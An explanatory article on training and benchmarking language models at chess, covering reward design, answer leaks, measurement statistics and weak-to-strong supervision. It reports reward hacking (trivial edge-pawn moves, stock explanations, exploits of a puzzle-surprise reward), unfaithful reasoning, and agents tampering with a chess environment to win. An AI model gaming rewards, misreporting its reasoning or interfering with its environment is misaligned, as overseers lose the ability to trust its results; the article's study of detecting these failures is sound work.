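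To test the judge, two of the researchers marked 96 and 73 answers without knowing which model had written them. Their marks for faithfulness had correlations of 0.68 and 0.43 with the judge's, so the judge's marks account for about 46% of the variation in one researcher's marks and 18% in the other's. That is too little to trust the verdict on a single answer. Averaging over 400 answers removes much of the random error, but not any bias common to all the judge's marks.

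The researchers told the judge to ignore whether the chess was correct. The original Qwen2.5 model, before any chess training, scored 6.3 for reasoning quality, higher than any of the trained models, even though only 12% of the moves it named were legal. A model can therefore score high by writing fluent nonsense, so the score is only informative alongside the share of legal moves.

The evidence for training on lines also comes from few runs. In smaller experiments with 15 million tokens of SFT, average quality fell from 4.2 to 2.4 with line data alone and from 4.6 to 2.1 with single-move data alone. Faithfulness may have fallen less than average quality did, but the clear advantage for line data appears in the larger runs, and the paper reports one run of each kind.

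Accurate explanations in the training data did not prevent poor reasoning. One small experiment trained a model on error-free text that a program had generated from Stockfish's search. After reinforcement learning, only 45% of the moves the model named were legal, and its quality score was 2.3. Dionisopoulos and colleagues think the text consisted mostly of stock phrases that were easy to memorise, with too few moves and evaluations.

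### Answers hidden in the prompt

A model can also find good moves from clues the designer accidentally left in the question. Hwang and colleagues' prompt lists the legal moves in SAN, which marks every checkmate with a hash and every check with a plus sign. Much higher accuracy on mates in one than on other puzzles of similar difficulty is a sign that the model is using these marks. To confirm this, the designer can delete the marks and rerun the test. If accuracy drops sharply, the model was relying on them.

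*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) adapts Hwang's prompt and asks for answers that give only the piece and the destination square, such as `Nf3` or `Rxf2`. This keeps the marks out of the answer, but they also need to be removed from the list of legal moves, where the model would read the hint. *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for language models, uses UCI instead of SAN.

Lists of candidate moves can leak the answer through their order. An engine running with `MultiPV` returns its moves from best to worst. If a program turns that output into a five-move question without shuffling, the first move is always right. Accuracy that changes with the right answer's position in the list is a sign of this problem. Shuffling the moves fixes it, and asking each question five times, with the right answer in a different position each time, confirms the fix.

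The choice of wrong moves can also leak the answer. If the right move is usually a capture and the other four are random, a model can do well by picking the capture. One test is to show the model the five moves without the board. Guessing gives 20%, so on 400 questions a score above about 24% is evidence of a leak. The remedy is to choose wrong moves that resemble the right one, such as other captures or other moves by the same piece, while keeping the gap in evaluation between the right move and the wrong ones.

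### Safe moves and easy points

When a model has to play a move without a list of legal ones, it can earn partial credit just for finding a legal move. Under rank grading, a random legal move earns 0.5 on average. Pushing a pawn at the edge of the board is legal in many positions, so a model that always tries it can earn this credit without analysing the position.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues saw this happen in a small run that trained only on choosing a move freely. Trivial moves, which they defined as any edge-pawn move (such as `a2a3`) and any shuffle of the king or a rook (such as `a1b1`), rose from 4% to 55% of the legal moves played. Legal answers rose from 34% to 82%, while the average rank of the legal moves fell from 0.63 to 0.52, barely better than random. If an illegal move earns 0, the average reward doubled from 0.21 to 0.43. Part of the fall in rank may have another cause,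 since the 0.63 average covers only the third of positions where the model played a legal move.

A run on all four tasks, with the same total number of questions, ended with 48% trivial moves and an average rank of 0.60. The researchers conclude that training on several tasks reduces reward hacking. The effect on trivial moves is modest, at about twice its standard error. The model trained on four tasks also got only a quarter as much practice on the task with the loophole. A comparison with equal practice on that task would show whether variety itself helps.

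The SFT data made a larger difference. In small runs, the final share of trivial moves was 64% after training on lines alone, 31% after single moves alone and 14% after single moves mixed with the other data. In the larger runs, the best-line model played trivial moves 25% of the time and the single-move model 12%. The best-line model reasoned more faithfully but relied more on trivial moves, so unfaithful reasoning and overuse of trivial moves need separate tests.

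The researchers also chose mostly middlegame and late-game positions to discourage trivial moves. They suspect this weakened the model's openings and contributed to its poor results in full games against OpenAI's o3. Value grading discourages trivial moves in sharp positions, where a wasted move loses the game and earns almost nothing. In a quiet position, `a2a3` may weaken the player's position so little that it still earns nearly full credit, so the training set needs enough positions where waiting is a mistake.

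Separate rewards for format and legality can also let a model score points without choosing good moves. *Or* (2025), a blog post subtitled "Teaching LLMs chess, the hard way", describes a small experiment that trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. It used four rewards: two for correct tags, one for a legal move, and one for the change in Stockfish's evaluation. The prompt listed all the legal moves. The total reward rose quickly, but the part for move quality hardly changed.

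Reading the answers revealed the reason. In three different positions, the model wrote almost the same sentences about putting pressure on Black and an exposed black king. It had learned to copy a legal move from the list and add a stock explanation. After that, only move quality could still earn the answers in a group different rewards, and the answers were so similar that their rewards differed little.

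When a model earns more reward without choosing better moves, its total score rises while its score for move quality stays flat. This pattern is visible only if the training program records each part of the reward separately. *The Weight of Silence* addresses the problem by scoring move quality only for legal moves. The same approach should apply to format, so an answer without the right tags should also get the minimum score.

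The author then switched to an 8-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned it on explanations from an older OpenAI model, keeping only those that ended in a move Stockfish rated highly. A new reward gave 1 for any move that lost less than 80 centipawns. After about 40 hours of training, the model's moves had improved, but it still blundered nearly half the time and lost to a friend of the author who was rated about 1000. It also played many passive moves, which the author attributes partly to a reward that mostly discouraged blunders.

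The model's explanations had become more plausible but were still unreliable. One describes a queen and a bishop against a queen and a rook as a material advantage, although a rook is normally worth more than a bishop. The same text later discusses a king move that would connect the model's rooks, although its list of the model's pieces includes no rooks.

### When the model composes the position

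A model that controls more than its own move has more to exploit. For example, Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language-model agents, told to win against a strong chess engine, interfered with the game environment instead of outplaying their opponent. Composing puzzles is a milder case, in which the model writes the position that the engine will grade.

Feng and colleagues trained a 200-million-parameter network on Lichess puzzles to generate new positions, then used reinforcement learning to make the puzzles more surprising. A position earned a reward of 1 if it had a unique solution and was counter-intuitive, 0 if it was legal but failed either test, and −2 if it was illegal.

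To measure surprise, they compared short and long searches by the engine. If $V_t$ is the evaluation after a search of length $t$ and $V_T$ is the final one, the critical point is the first moment at which the two are close:

$$v_{cp} = \min t \quad \text{such that} \quad |V_T - V_t| \le \epsilon$$

A late critical point means even Stockfish needed a long search to find the solution. The surprise score was 0.8 times the critical-point feature, minus a deduction for capturing material, since captures are obvious moves to consider. The deduction for capturing a queen was 0.1, equal to the pass mark.

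The researchers chose these weights by testing how well different formulas ranked surprising puzzles above ordinary ones, using 84 hand-picked examples for tuning and 41 for testing. The chosen formula reached an average precision of 0.74 on the test examples, where 1 is a perfect ranking. That figure is slightly inflated because they also used the test examples to choose between formulas.

The network earned the reward in several ways without composing better puzzles. It often repeated one successful puzzle. It also added pieces, such as a second white queen or a third black knight, which made positions more complicated and less realistic. In other positions, it gave the defender a series of pointless checks. These checks make the position harder for an engine to resolve but would not surprise a person.

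The team added filters against the first two tricks. A puzzle earned 1 only if its position and solution differed enough from those of earlier successful puzzles and the network's choices in writing it were unpredictable enough. A position earned nothing if either side had more pieces of any type than it has at the start of a game. This rule also rejects some legal positions, since a player can get a second queen by promoting a pawn. The team also penalized the network for moving away from its original, Lichess-trained version, and mixed good Lichess puzzles into the training. None of these filters targets the pointless checks directly.

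With the filters in place, the share of generated positions that passed both tests rose from 0.22% to 2.5%, compared with 2.1% of existing Lichess puzzles. Almost all of the gain came from the surprise score, while the share of positions with a unique solution stayed around 20%.

People may not like a puzzle that passes the engine's tests, so eight strong players rated ten puzzles from each of four sources on a scale from 0 to 3.

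| Source | Realism | Creativity | Fun | Counter-intuitiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess books | 2.74 | 2.39 | 2.22 | 2.05 |
| Lichess | 2.53 | 1.70 | 1.49 | 1.70 |
| Generated, selected by the reward | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| Generated, selected by people | 2.59 | 2.48 | 2.56 | 2.12 |

The third row is the fairest test of the reward. Its puzzles were more creative and more fun than those from Lichess, so the reward captured something that players value. But they were also the least realistic of the four sets, despite the filters. The paper's text ranks them above Lichess on realism, but its figures show the opposite. The puzzles in the last row beat the book puzzles on everything except realism. Human taste contributed much to that result, because experienced players had chosen those puzzles from the 50 highest-scoring positions in each theme.

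Three well-known experts, Amatzia Avni, Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler, then reviewed a booklet of the hand-picked puzzles and praised its creativity. Their praise shows that the system can help people find excellent puzzles, but not that the reward can identify them without human help. The researchers also took their ideas of creativity and some of their examples from books by Avni and Levitt, so those two experts were partly judging the puzzles by their own standards.

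### Checks to run

The first useful check is a task left out of training. Dionisopoulos and colleagues gave their models 600 unusual positions and asked for checkmate in one move, accepting any move that mates. Accuracy fell during reinforcement learning in seven of nine small runs, all except the two that relied on best lines. In the larger runs, it fell from 7.0% to 5.3% for the single-move model, stayed level for the best-line model, and rose from 10.7% to 14.8% for the model trained on both. These scores are all low, but they are better evidence for line data than the language model's marks, because whether a move is mate can be checked against the rules of chess.

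A second engine can show whether a model has learned to exploit the first. Suppose a model trains on Stockfish's expected scores, and its average score on new positions rises from 0.48 to 0.56. If Leela's average for the same moves rises only from 0.48 to 0.50, most of the apparent gain is suspect. Agreement between the engines is weaker evidence that the gain is real, since both can misjudge a fortress.

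Reading samples of a model's answers reveals faults that nobody thought to measure. If a fault affects 5% of answers, a random sample of 60 will include at least one example about 95% of the time. Reading the highest-rewarded answers also helps, because tricks that earn reward are concentrated there. So does comparing answers to different positions, which exposed the stock phrases in the Llama model. A program can count the most common moves and sentences before and after training and flag any that have become much more frequent.

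Software can also check much of the written analysis. A program can extract the line the model expects, confirm that it starts with the chosen move, and play it out to check that each move is legal. An engine can then test the opponent's replies. In puzzle 00008, a model might defend the inferior capture `h2g3` with the line `h2g3 a7a6 e6e7`. Every move is legal, but the plan works only if Black wastes a turn with `a7a6` instead of taking the white rook on e6. Comparing the expected reply with the engine's best one reveals the mistake.

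Bhaskar and colleagues combine such checks with a language model as judge. The judge receives an automatic blunder check of the main line and Stockfish's evaluation after the first move. It then gives separate marks from 1 to 5 for avoiding false statements about the board, avoiding false chess ideas, and readability, with a short reason for each. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) also uses tools to evaluate chess commentary. This division makes sense because a program is better than a language model at finding illegal moves and blunders, while claims about plans or weak squares still need a reader to assess them.

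Even a sound line of analysis doesn't show that the model used it to choose its move. One test is to cut the analysis short, or replace part of it with a different argument, and ask for the move again. If the move almost never changes, the analysis probably has little influence on it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) applies behavioural tests and tests on individual tokens to this problem.

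*Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* argues for supervising the reasoning in ways that a program can verify. Adding these checks to the reward could discourage false lines, but the model could also learn to attach a short, safe line to a move it chose for other reasons. At least one check, such as cutting the analysis short, should therefore stay out of the reward.

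## Measuring models with puzzles and full games

Researchers comparing models from different developers need to test them all the same way. Some tests ask for one move in each of many separate positions, which is cheap to run and easy to grade. Others have the model play full games, which is closer to what people usually mean by chess ability. The two kinds of test can rank models differently, and scores on either can depend as much on the test's settings as on the model.

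### One hundred positions from simulated games

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) is worth examining closely because Epoch has published its method, a comparison with human players and its response to an outside audit. The test has 100 positions, each with a single best move according to Stockfish. A program produced them in four steps:

1. It played the first six moves for each side at random.
2. Stockfish continued the game at a randomly chosen playing strength.
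3. After the game, Stockfish at full strength looked for positions with a single best move that the weakened player had missed.
4. The program discarded positions where the best move captured an undefended piece, or captured a more valuable piece with a less valuable one, because such moves are usually obvious.

About five games yielded one usable position, so the whole set took roughly 500 games. The random opening moves lead to positions that people rarely reach, which limits how much a model can gain from remembered games. The third step makes the puzzles harder, but their difficulty then depends on what a weakened Stockfish overlooks, and people or language models may overlook different things.

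The model receives a FEN and a request for the best move, without a list of legal moves. It can write up to a million tokens per puzzle before submitting its answer, and a program gives credit only for an exact match with the answer key.

Epoch's description requires the answer to be "a four-character string" with the start and end squares, such as `b1c3`. This works for every move except a promotion, which takes a fifth character in UCI notation, and the description gives no rule for that case. A model that follows the instructions cannot match a key of `h7h8q`. If the key is `h7h8` instead, a model that adds the `q` fails, while one that answers `h7h8` gets credit even if its solution was to promote to a rook. Each affected puzzle could change a score by one percentage point, so the designer should either ask for the fifth character or exclude promotions.

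When Epoch AI published the test on 10 December 2025, the best model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles. By late November 2026 the best score was 83%, according to Epoch AI's page *GPT-5.2*. GPT-5.2 itself, which OpenAI released the day after the test came out, scores 48%. The first figure comes from version 1 of the test and the other two from version 2, but the two versions give broadly similar results, so the change of version cannot explain a rise of more than 40 points.

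### How precise is a score out of 100?

If the 100 puzzles are a random sample of those the generator could produce, the standard error of a score is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of puzzles. For a score of 83%, this gives 3.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, using the Wilson method, which remains reliable for small samples and for scores near 0 or 100%. A score near 50% is uncertain by almost ten points either way. Narrowing that to three points would take about 1,070 puzzles.

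Two models can be compared more precisely when they answer the same puzzles, because only the puzzles that one solves and the other misses affect the comparison. Suppose one model solves 83 puzzles and another solves 78, with nine solved only by the first and four only by the second. Two equally good models would split those 13 puzzles at least this unevenly about 27% of the time, so the five-puzzle lead is weak evidence that the first model is better.

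Repeating a test on the same puzzles shows how much a model's score varies between runs, but not how well the score would carry over to new puzzles. Lesort and colleagues ran Gemini 3.5 Flash three times on their 559 test puzzles in 2026 and reported a score of 55.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs. The sampling error from the choice of puzzles is about 2.1 points, more than three times as large.

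Epoch also tested five human players on 20 randomly chosen puzzles each. The players worked alone, without an engine. One player accidentally saw an engine's solution to a puzzle, so Epoch excluded that puzzle from the player's score. The table adds 95% intervals, again using the Wilson method.

| Player's rating | Correct | Score | 95% interval | Average time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2400 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% | 2.0 minutes |
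| 2035 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 53–89% | Not reported |
| 2265 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 30–70% | 3.2 minutes |
| 1700 | 9 of 19 | 47% | 27–68% | 6.5 minutes |
| 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22–61% | 6.8 minutes |

The intervals overlap so much that the order of the players means little, but the results do show that the puzzles are hard even for strong players who spend a few minutes on each. We can't conclude that the model with 83% is better at them than a player rated 2400, because the two were tested under different conditions. The sampled puzzles were harder than the full set, with AI models averaging 5.4 points lower on them, and the player spent two minutes per puzzle while the model could write a million tokens.

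### What an audit found

Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the test in October 2026 and gave it a "Verified" verdict. The auditors found that the language model used to extract the final move from each reply made a negligible number of errors. More seriously, several configurations of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token budget without giving an answer. The auditors also found that Epoch had not publicly documented the differences between versions, and that token budgets and extraction models varied within a single recorded version.

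A model's score can change considerably depending on how unanswered puzzles are counted. Suppose a model is given 100 puzzles, solves 60, gets 20 wrong and runs out of tokens on the other 20. Its score is 60% if the unanswered puzzles count as failures and 75% if they are excluded. The lower figure is the share of puzzles a user would get solved with that token budget, while the higher one is the model's accuracy on the puzzles it could finish, which are probably the easier ones.

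Epoch released version 2 on 14 October 2026 and reran every model it could. The model now submits its move through a tool, and a program compares it with the answer key, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. If a reply reaches the model's own output limit, typically 128,000 tokens, the program prompts the model to continue. If the full budget runs out, the program prompts the model for an immediate answer at its lowest reasoning effort and records that the answer was forced.

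Forcing an answer produces a move for nearly every puzzle, but that move is a hurried guess. If many answers are forced, a larger budget could raise the score, so the share of forced answers should be reported with the score. Content filters are a much smaller problem. They blocked 25 of 14,800 answers in version 2.0.0 and none of 400 in version 2.0.1.

Epoch also disclosed that its records were insufficient to verify which version of Stockfish had created the puzzles. Researchers therefore cannot reproduce the original labels with confidence, but they can still check whether any puzzle has a second solution by searching 40 million nodes in each of the 100 positions and comparing the best two moves. At the speed that Stockfish's developers measured, the search would take under an hour on one processor core.

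Epoch AI has made the chess benchmark open source, so later models could learn its answers in training. Its *Mystery Game Puzzles*, released in July 2026, keeps the game secret to avoid this. It has 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, again with one best move each, and Epoch publishes neither the prompt nor any examples or transcripts. This makes it hard for developers to prepare models for the test, but outsiders also can't check the answer key. Illegal moves count as wrong, and the program records replies without a recognisable move separately as unanswered.

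The best score on the secret game was 95% in late November 2026, and GPT-5.2 scored 23%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the chess scores because the two tests may differ in difficulty. Still, a 95% score on a secret game is some evidence that models' recent progress on such puzzles does not come only from preparing for chess. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists both tests among the 59 benchmarks behind its index of model capabilities.

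### Finding out which skill is missing

A wrong answer to a puzzle doesn't show whether the model misread the board, misunderstood a rule, overlooked a reply or made a typing error. Other tests separate these causes by changing what the model receives and what it has to do.

| Test | What the model receives | Its task | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's chess puzzles | A FEN | Find one move | Stockfish's choice |
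| ChessQA | A position, sometimes with moves or answer options | Answer 50 kinds of question | Rules, puzzle keys, Stockfish, expert comments |
| ChessArena | A position or move history, usually with legal moves | Play other models | Game results |
| LLM CHESS | Tools that show the board and legal moves | Play a random opponent or a weakened engine | Game results |
| RetroChessBench | A final position | Work out earlier moves | Replay under the rules, or review of a written proof |

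*ChessQA* has 3,500 questions in five categories. *Structural* questions cover the rules, and the model might have to list every legal move or give the FEN after a sequence of up to 15 moves. In *Motifs*, it identifies patterns such as pins and forks. In *Short Tactics*, it solves Lichess puzzles and is graded on the first move. In *Position Judgment*, it picks Stockfish's evaluation from several numbers, and in *Semantic*, it picks the comment that best fits a position. A model that fails at tactics but answers the structural questions well probably needs better calculation. If it fails both, its errors may begin with misreading the board. The models tested in 2025 had weaknesses in all five categories.

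The categories also differ in how certain their answers are. The rules of chess determine the answers to the structural questions, whereas the evaluations in *Position Judgment* depend on the engine's version. One form of the task offers −400, −200, 0, 200 and 400 centipawns as options. Stockfish's change of scale in September 2026 turns an evaluation of +240 into +304, so the nearest option becomes 400 instead of 200, even though the engine's assessment of the position hasn't changed.

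ChessArena, by Liu and colleagues, tests different skills by changing the conditions of play. In "bullet" mode, the model must give a move without written reasoning. "Blitz" mode allows reasoning, and "standard" mode requires it. In "blindfold" mode, the model sees only the moves so far and must work out the position. Comparing bullet and blitz results shows how much written reasoning helps, and comparing blindfold results with the others shows how well the model keeps track of the board.

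Liu and colleagues ran more than 800 games with 13 models in 2025. Nearly all played poorly in bullet mode. No model beat Maia-1100, a program that imitates amateur players and has a Lichess rating of about 1600. Some models did worse than a player that picks legal moves at random. These models lost mainly by failing to give a legal move in the required format, though most had a list of legal moves.

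*RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tests whether a model can work out how a given position arose. Seven of the twelve tasks ask for a complete game that reaches the position in an exact number of half-moves. Four ask for the only possible final sequence of moves, and one asks for both possible last moves. A chess engine is of little use here because it searches forward from a position.

A program can verify a constructed game by replaying it, so any legal solution of the right length earns full credit. A proof that no other ending is possible is harder to grade. Pricope grades these proofs using a language model with a detailed marking guide. The grader belongs to the same family as the model under test, so the two may share errors. UCI notation is insufficient for one task, in which a pawn captures on c8 and promotes to a rook. The move is written `b7c8r` whether the pawn captured a rook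 or a knight, but these are different answers.

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its "high" reasoning setting, gave the correct final answer in 2 of 24 attempts without tools and 6 of 24 when it could run code. In one task, it found a legal game of 47 half-moves but claimed the required 45 was impossible because a pawn on g6 blocked a bishop's path. In the reference solution, the bishop passes through g6 before the pawn arrives. With code, the model found the right ending in 4 of 8 attempts at the unique-ending tasks but gave a complete proof in only 1.

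These success rates don't estimate GPT-6 Astra's general ability at such problems, because Pricope selected most of the tasks after seeing the model fail on them. The selection may also make code look more helpful than it is. Pricope included some tasks because the model had failed them without code, and a model will usually do somewhat better on such tasks on a second try, even without help.

### Playing a whole game

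In *LLM CHESS*, the model plays Black and has three tools, which show the board, list the legal moves and make a move. It sees no game history. It loses if it fails three times in a row to give a valid action, or goes ten conversation turns without moving. Games end as draws after 100 moves by each side.

The first opponent picks its moves at random. A win scores one point and a draw half a point, as is standard in chess. The table shows three results from 2025, each based on 30 games.

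| Model | Won | Drawn | Lost by checkmate | Lost by failing to follow instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (medium effort) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 0% | 96.7% | 3.3% | 0% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 60% | 32% |

Qwen2.5-Max outscored DeepSeek-R1 without winning a game. Its games lasted 197 half-moves on average, close to the limit of 200, so it followed the instructions reliably but could not beat an opponent who played at random. DeepSeek-R1 won more than half of the games in which it made no format or tool error. A single score would not show whether a model needs to get better at chess or at following instructions.

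The number of attempts allowed per move also affects the result. If a model gives an illegal move 1% of the time and one such move loses the game, it will forfeit about a third of its 40-move games. With three independent attempts per move, it would almost never forfeit. Models can give illegal answers even when the prompt lists every legal move. In Lesort's study, one model, Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor, did so 9% of the time, though some of these answers may be formatting errors.

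### Average centipawn loss and accuracy

A game's result gives little information about the individual moves, so researchers also use an engine to grade them. Average centipawn loss (ACPL) is the most common measure. For a player who makes *N* moves, it is

$$\text{ACPL} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\; b_i - e_i)$$

where $b_i$ is the evaluation of the best move at turn *i* and $e_i$ is the evaluation of the move played, both from the player's viewpoint. If a player loses 0, 10, 30 and 360 centipawns on four moves, the ACPL is 100, and one mistake accounts for 90% of it. A forced mate can distort the average even more, so the grader needs a cap and should state it.

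ACPL depends heavily on the games used to measure it. Against a random opponent, a model soon reaches won positions, where large centipawn losses hardly matter. A strong opponent creates threats that make good moves harder to find, which raises the same model's ACPL. Quiet positions lower it, because almost any sensible move is nearly as good as the best.

Long endgames in drawn positions also lower a model's average centipawn loss (ACPL). Suppose a model loses 60 centipawns per move over the first 40 moves, then shuffles its king for 60 moves in a drawn position and loses 2 per move. Its ACPL falls from 60 to about 25, although it hasn't played any better. A model that forfeits early through an illegal move may also have a low ACPL, because the illegal move has no evaluation and the game ends before the difficult part.

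Measuring moves by winning chances reduces some of these problems. *LLM CHESS* converts evaluations to the Lichess Win% and calls a move an inaccuracy if it lowers Win% by at least 10 points, a mistake at 20 and a blunder at 30. In 2025, GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves. OpenAI's o4-mini blundered on 11.2% at low reasoning effort and 4.2% at medium effort.

But these categories also depend on how the game is going. A player whose Win% is below 30 can't lose another 30 points, so no move can count as a blunder once the evaluation is worse than about −230 centipawns. Below about −600, no move can count as an inaccuracy. A model that ruins its position early and then plays badly for 50 moves can therefore finish with a low blunder rate.

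The fairest way to compare models is to give them all the same positions from ordinary games and report each model's average loss in expected score. If the positions must come from the models' own games, researchers should use the same opponents for each model, report decided positions separately and state how many moves were graded. Comparisons over time also need a single engine version, because the value of a centipawn changes between versions.

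### Why a good solver can lose games

A puzzle score measures how often a model finds the best move when one move stands out. The result of a game also depends on how often the model makes a serious mistake in other positions. At o4-mini's 4.2% blunder rate, a model would get through 40 moves without a blunder only 18% of the time, if blunders were independent. An opponent that plays random moves will often fail to punish a blunder, but a strong opponent will usually punish it.

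A network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned only on puzzles solved more of them but played worse. A large gain on puzzles is therefore good evidence of better tactical calculation, but showing that a model plays better requires testing it in full games.

### What an Elo rating means

An Elo rating summarises results against particular opponents. If a model has rating *R* and its opponent has rating $R_i$, the model's expected score is

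$$E_i = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_i-R)/400}}$$

*LLM CHESS* treats the opponents' ratings as fixed and finds the rating *R* at which the model's expected scores add up to the points it actually won. The opponent is Dragon 1, a version of the Komodo chess engine with 25 skill levels. Level 1 corresponds to a Chess.com rating of about 250, and each further level adds 125.

For example, suppose a model scores 21 points in 30 games against an opponent rated 750. An expected score of 0.70 corresponds to a lead of 147 points, so the model's estimated rating is 897. Its standard error is

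$$SE = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i E_i(1-E_i)}}$$

which gives 69 points here, or a 95% interval of roughly 761 to 1033. The formula treats every game as a win or a loss, so it overstates the error somewhat when there are many draws. Opponents of similar strength give the most information. If the opponent is 400 points weaker, the uncertainty from 30 games grows to about 216 points either way. If the model wins every game, the method produces no finite rating at all.

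The interval doesn't account for errors in the opponent's own rating. The ratings for Dragon's skill levels are estimates from Chess.com games, and a constant error in them would shift every model's rating by the same amount. A weakened engine may also make different mistakes from a person with the same rating, for instance by mixing strong moves with sudden blunders. A rating can depend heavily on the choice of opponents. DeepMind's network, for example, was rated about 600 points higher against people than against programs.

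In 2025, the best model that *LLM CHESS* rated this way was o3 at low effort, with a rating of 758. Doroshenko (2026) reported in *AI Benchmark Digest* that by May 2026, GPT-5.5 at medium effort led the project's leaderboard with 1532, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 1511. The top rating has risen a lot since 2025, but the gap between the two leaders is tiny. A 21-point lead means an expected score of 0.53, and confirming it would take more than 2,000 games per model, ignoring draws.

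Ratings from different leaderboards aren't interchangeable. Doroshenko's *AI Benchmark Digest* of April 2026 lists a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1874 on another chess leaderboard, about 360 points above its rating from *LLM CHESS*. A model's rating also depends on its reasoning setting. On a third leaderboard, ChessBench, GPT-6 Astra was rated 1745 at its "XHigh" setting and 1531 at "High" on 27 October 2026, according to Pricope. Its "High" rating is close to GPT-5.5's rating on *LLM CHESS*, but this doesn't mean that the two models play equally well.

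ChessArena's ratings are relative in a different way, because they come mostly from games between language models. Each model starts at 1500, and Liu and colleagues publish its rating once the rating deviation, a measure of uncertainty similar to a standard error, falls to 100 or below. A published rating can still be off by about 200 points in either direction. Programs of stable strength, such as Maia-1100, help connect such ratings to a familiar scale.

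### What to report

Another researcher should be able to repeat a test and tell a chess mistake from a technical failure. That requires the following information:

- The engine's exact version, neural network and options, the search limit for each position, and any tablebases it used. If the engine was an opponent, its skill setting and the source of its rating are also necessary.
- The grading rule, including the treatment of equally good moves, alternative mates and promotions. For puzzles with several moves, the report should state whether the model had to find the whole line or only the first move.
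- The source and version of the positions, with the date of the test.
- The full prompt, the move notation, and whether the model saw the legal moves or the game's history.
- The exact model version, its reasoning setting, its tools and its token budget. In Lesort's study, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite averaged 14 output tokens per answer and Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor averaged 8,227, so their scores compare very different amounts of written reasoning.
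- The number of illegal moves, unreadable answers, timeouts, content-filter failures and forced answers, with the number of retries allowed and the effect of each failure on the score.
- The number of positions or games and a 95% confidence interval. If the researcher ran the test several times, the variation between runs should appear separately.

A report can state the main result of a puzzle test in a sentence or two: "The model solved 83 of 100 positions (95% interval 74–89%), given only the FEN and a budget of one million tokens per position. We scored answers by exact match and counted two illegal moves and three forced answers as wrong."

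## Using chess answers to test weak supervision

Researchers can also withhold the right answers during training. A weaker, less reliable supervisor labels the positions, and the researchers consult the answer key only afterwards, to measure how well the supervision worked. This matters because developers train language models partly on human judgments, and people may be unable to judge the work of a model that understands a task better than they do. With chess, researchers can measure how much a supervisor's mistakes hurt the model's performance, something that may be unknown on tasks people can't judge.

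### A small model teaches a larger one

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the best-known experiment of this kind at OpenAI. A small language model stood in for the human supervisor and a larger one for the superhuman model. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the computing power used to pretrain them spanned seven orders of magnitude. The chess part used Lichess puzzles:

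1. The researchers trained a small model, the supervisor, on 50,000 puzzles with the true answers.
2. The supervisor answered another 50,000 puzzles, getting some of them wrong.
3. A larger model, the student, trained on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.
4. A second copy of the larger model trained on true answers, to show what it could achieve with perfect supervision. Its score is the ceiling.
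5. All three models answered 5,000 new puzzles, and the researchers checked the first move against the answer key.

The prompt gave the moves of the game up to the puzzle. The models' pretraining data had included games in this format by players rated 1800 or higher.

If the student copied its supervisor perfectly, the two would get the same score. Burns and colleagues measure how far the student gets beyond that with the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

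$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor solves 30% of the puzzles, the student 42% and the ceiling model 60%, the PGR is 12/30, or 40%.

PGR is unreliable when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling model. With 5,000 test puzzles and scores near 50%, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. A PGR of 50% then has a standard error of about 2 points if the supervisor and ceiling scores are 40 points apart, but about 21 points if they are 4 points apart.

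PGR also does not account for what the student could do before training. Suppose the supervisor solves 20% of puzzles, the student already solves 45%, and training on the supervisor's answers lowers the student's score to 40%. With a ceiling of 70%, the PGR is 40%, even though training made the student worse. In the chess experiment, some students with much weaker supervisors similarly did worse than the same model without puzzle training.

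### How chess differed from the language tasks

Burns and colleagues ran the same experiment on 22 language benchmarks and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer.

| Task | PGR with plain training | With larger students | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | Rises | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers |
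| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in size | Falls | Training through models of intermediate size |
| Preferred replies | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Roughly constant | First training on the replies without the preferences |

In chess, PGR fell because larger models had higher ceilings but gained little from a very weak supervisor. Since small gaps in size had worked better, the researchers tried crossing a large gap in three steps. The supervisor taught a slightly larger model, which labelled 50,000 new puzzles for the next one, and so on. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in predicting preferred replies.

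The confidence method had the largest effect on the language benchmarks. With the weakest supervisor and largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Part of the method works only when there are few possible answers, so it would be hard to apply to chess moves. A simpler approach is to keep only the labels the supervisor is most confident about. In both language and chess, this helped when about 60% of the labels were correct but stopped helping once around 70% to 80% were correct.

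A supervisor may also be reliable on easy problems and unable to judge hard ones. To simulate this, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers only for puzzles rated below a cutoff between 800 and 1300. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, often up to a rating of 1500 or more. On puzzles rated above 2000, the training made little difference or made the models slightly worse.

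### Filtering a very bad teacher

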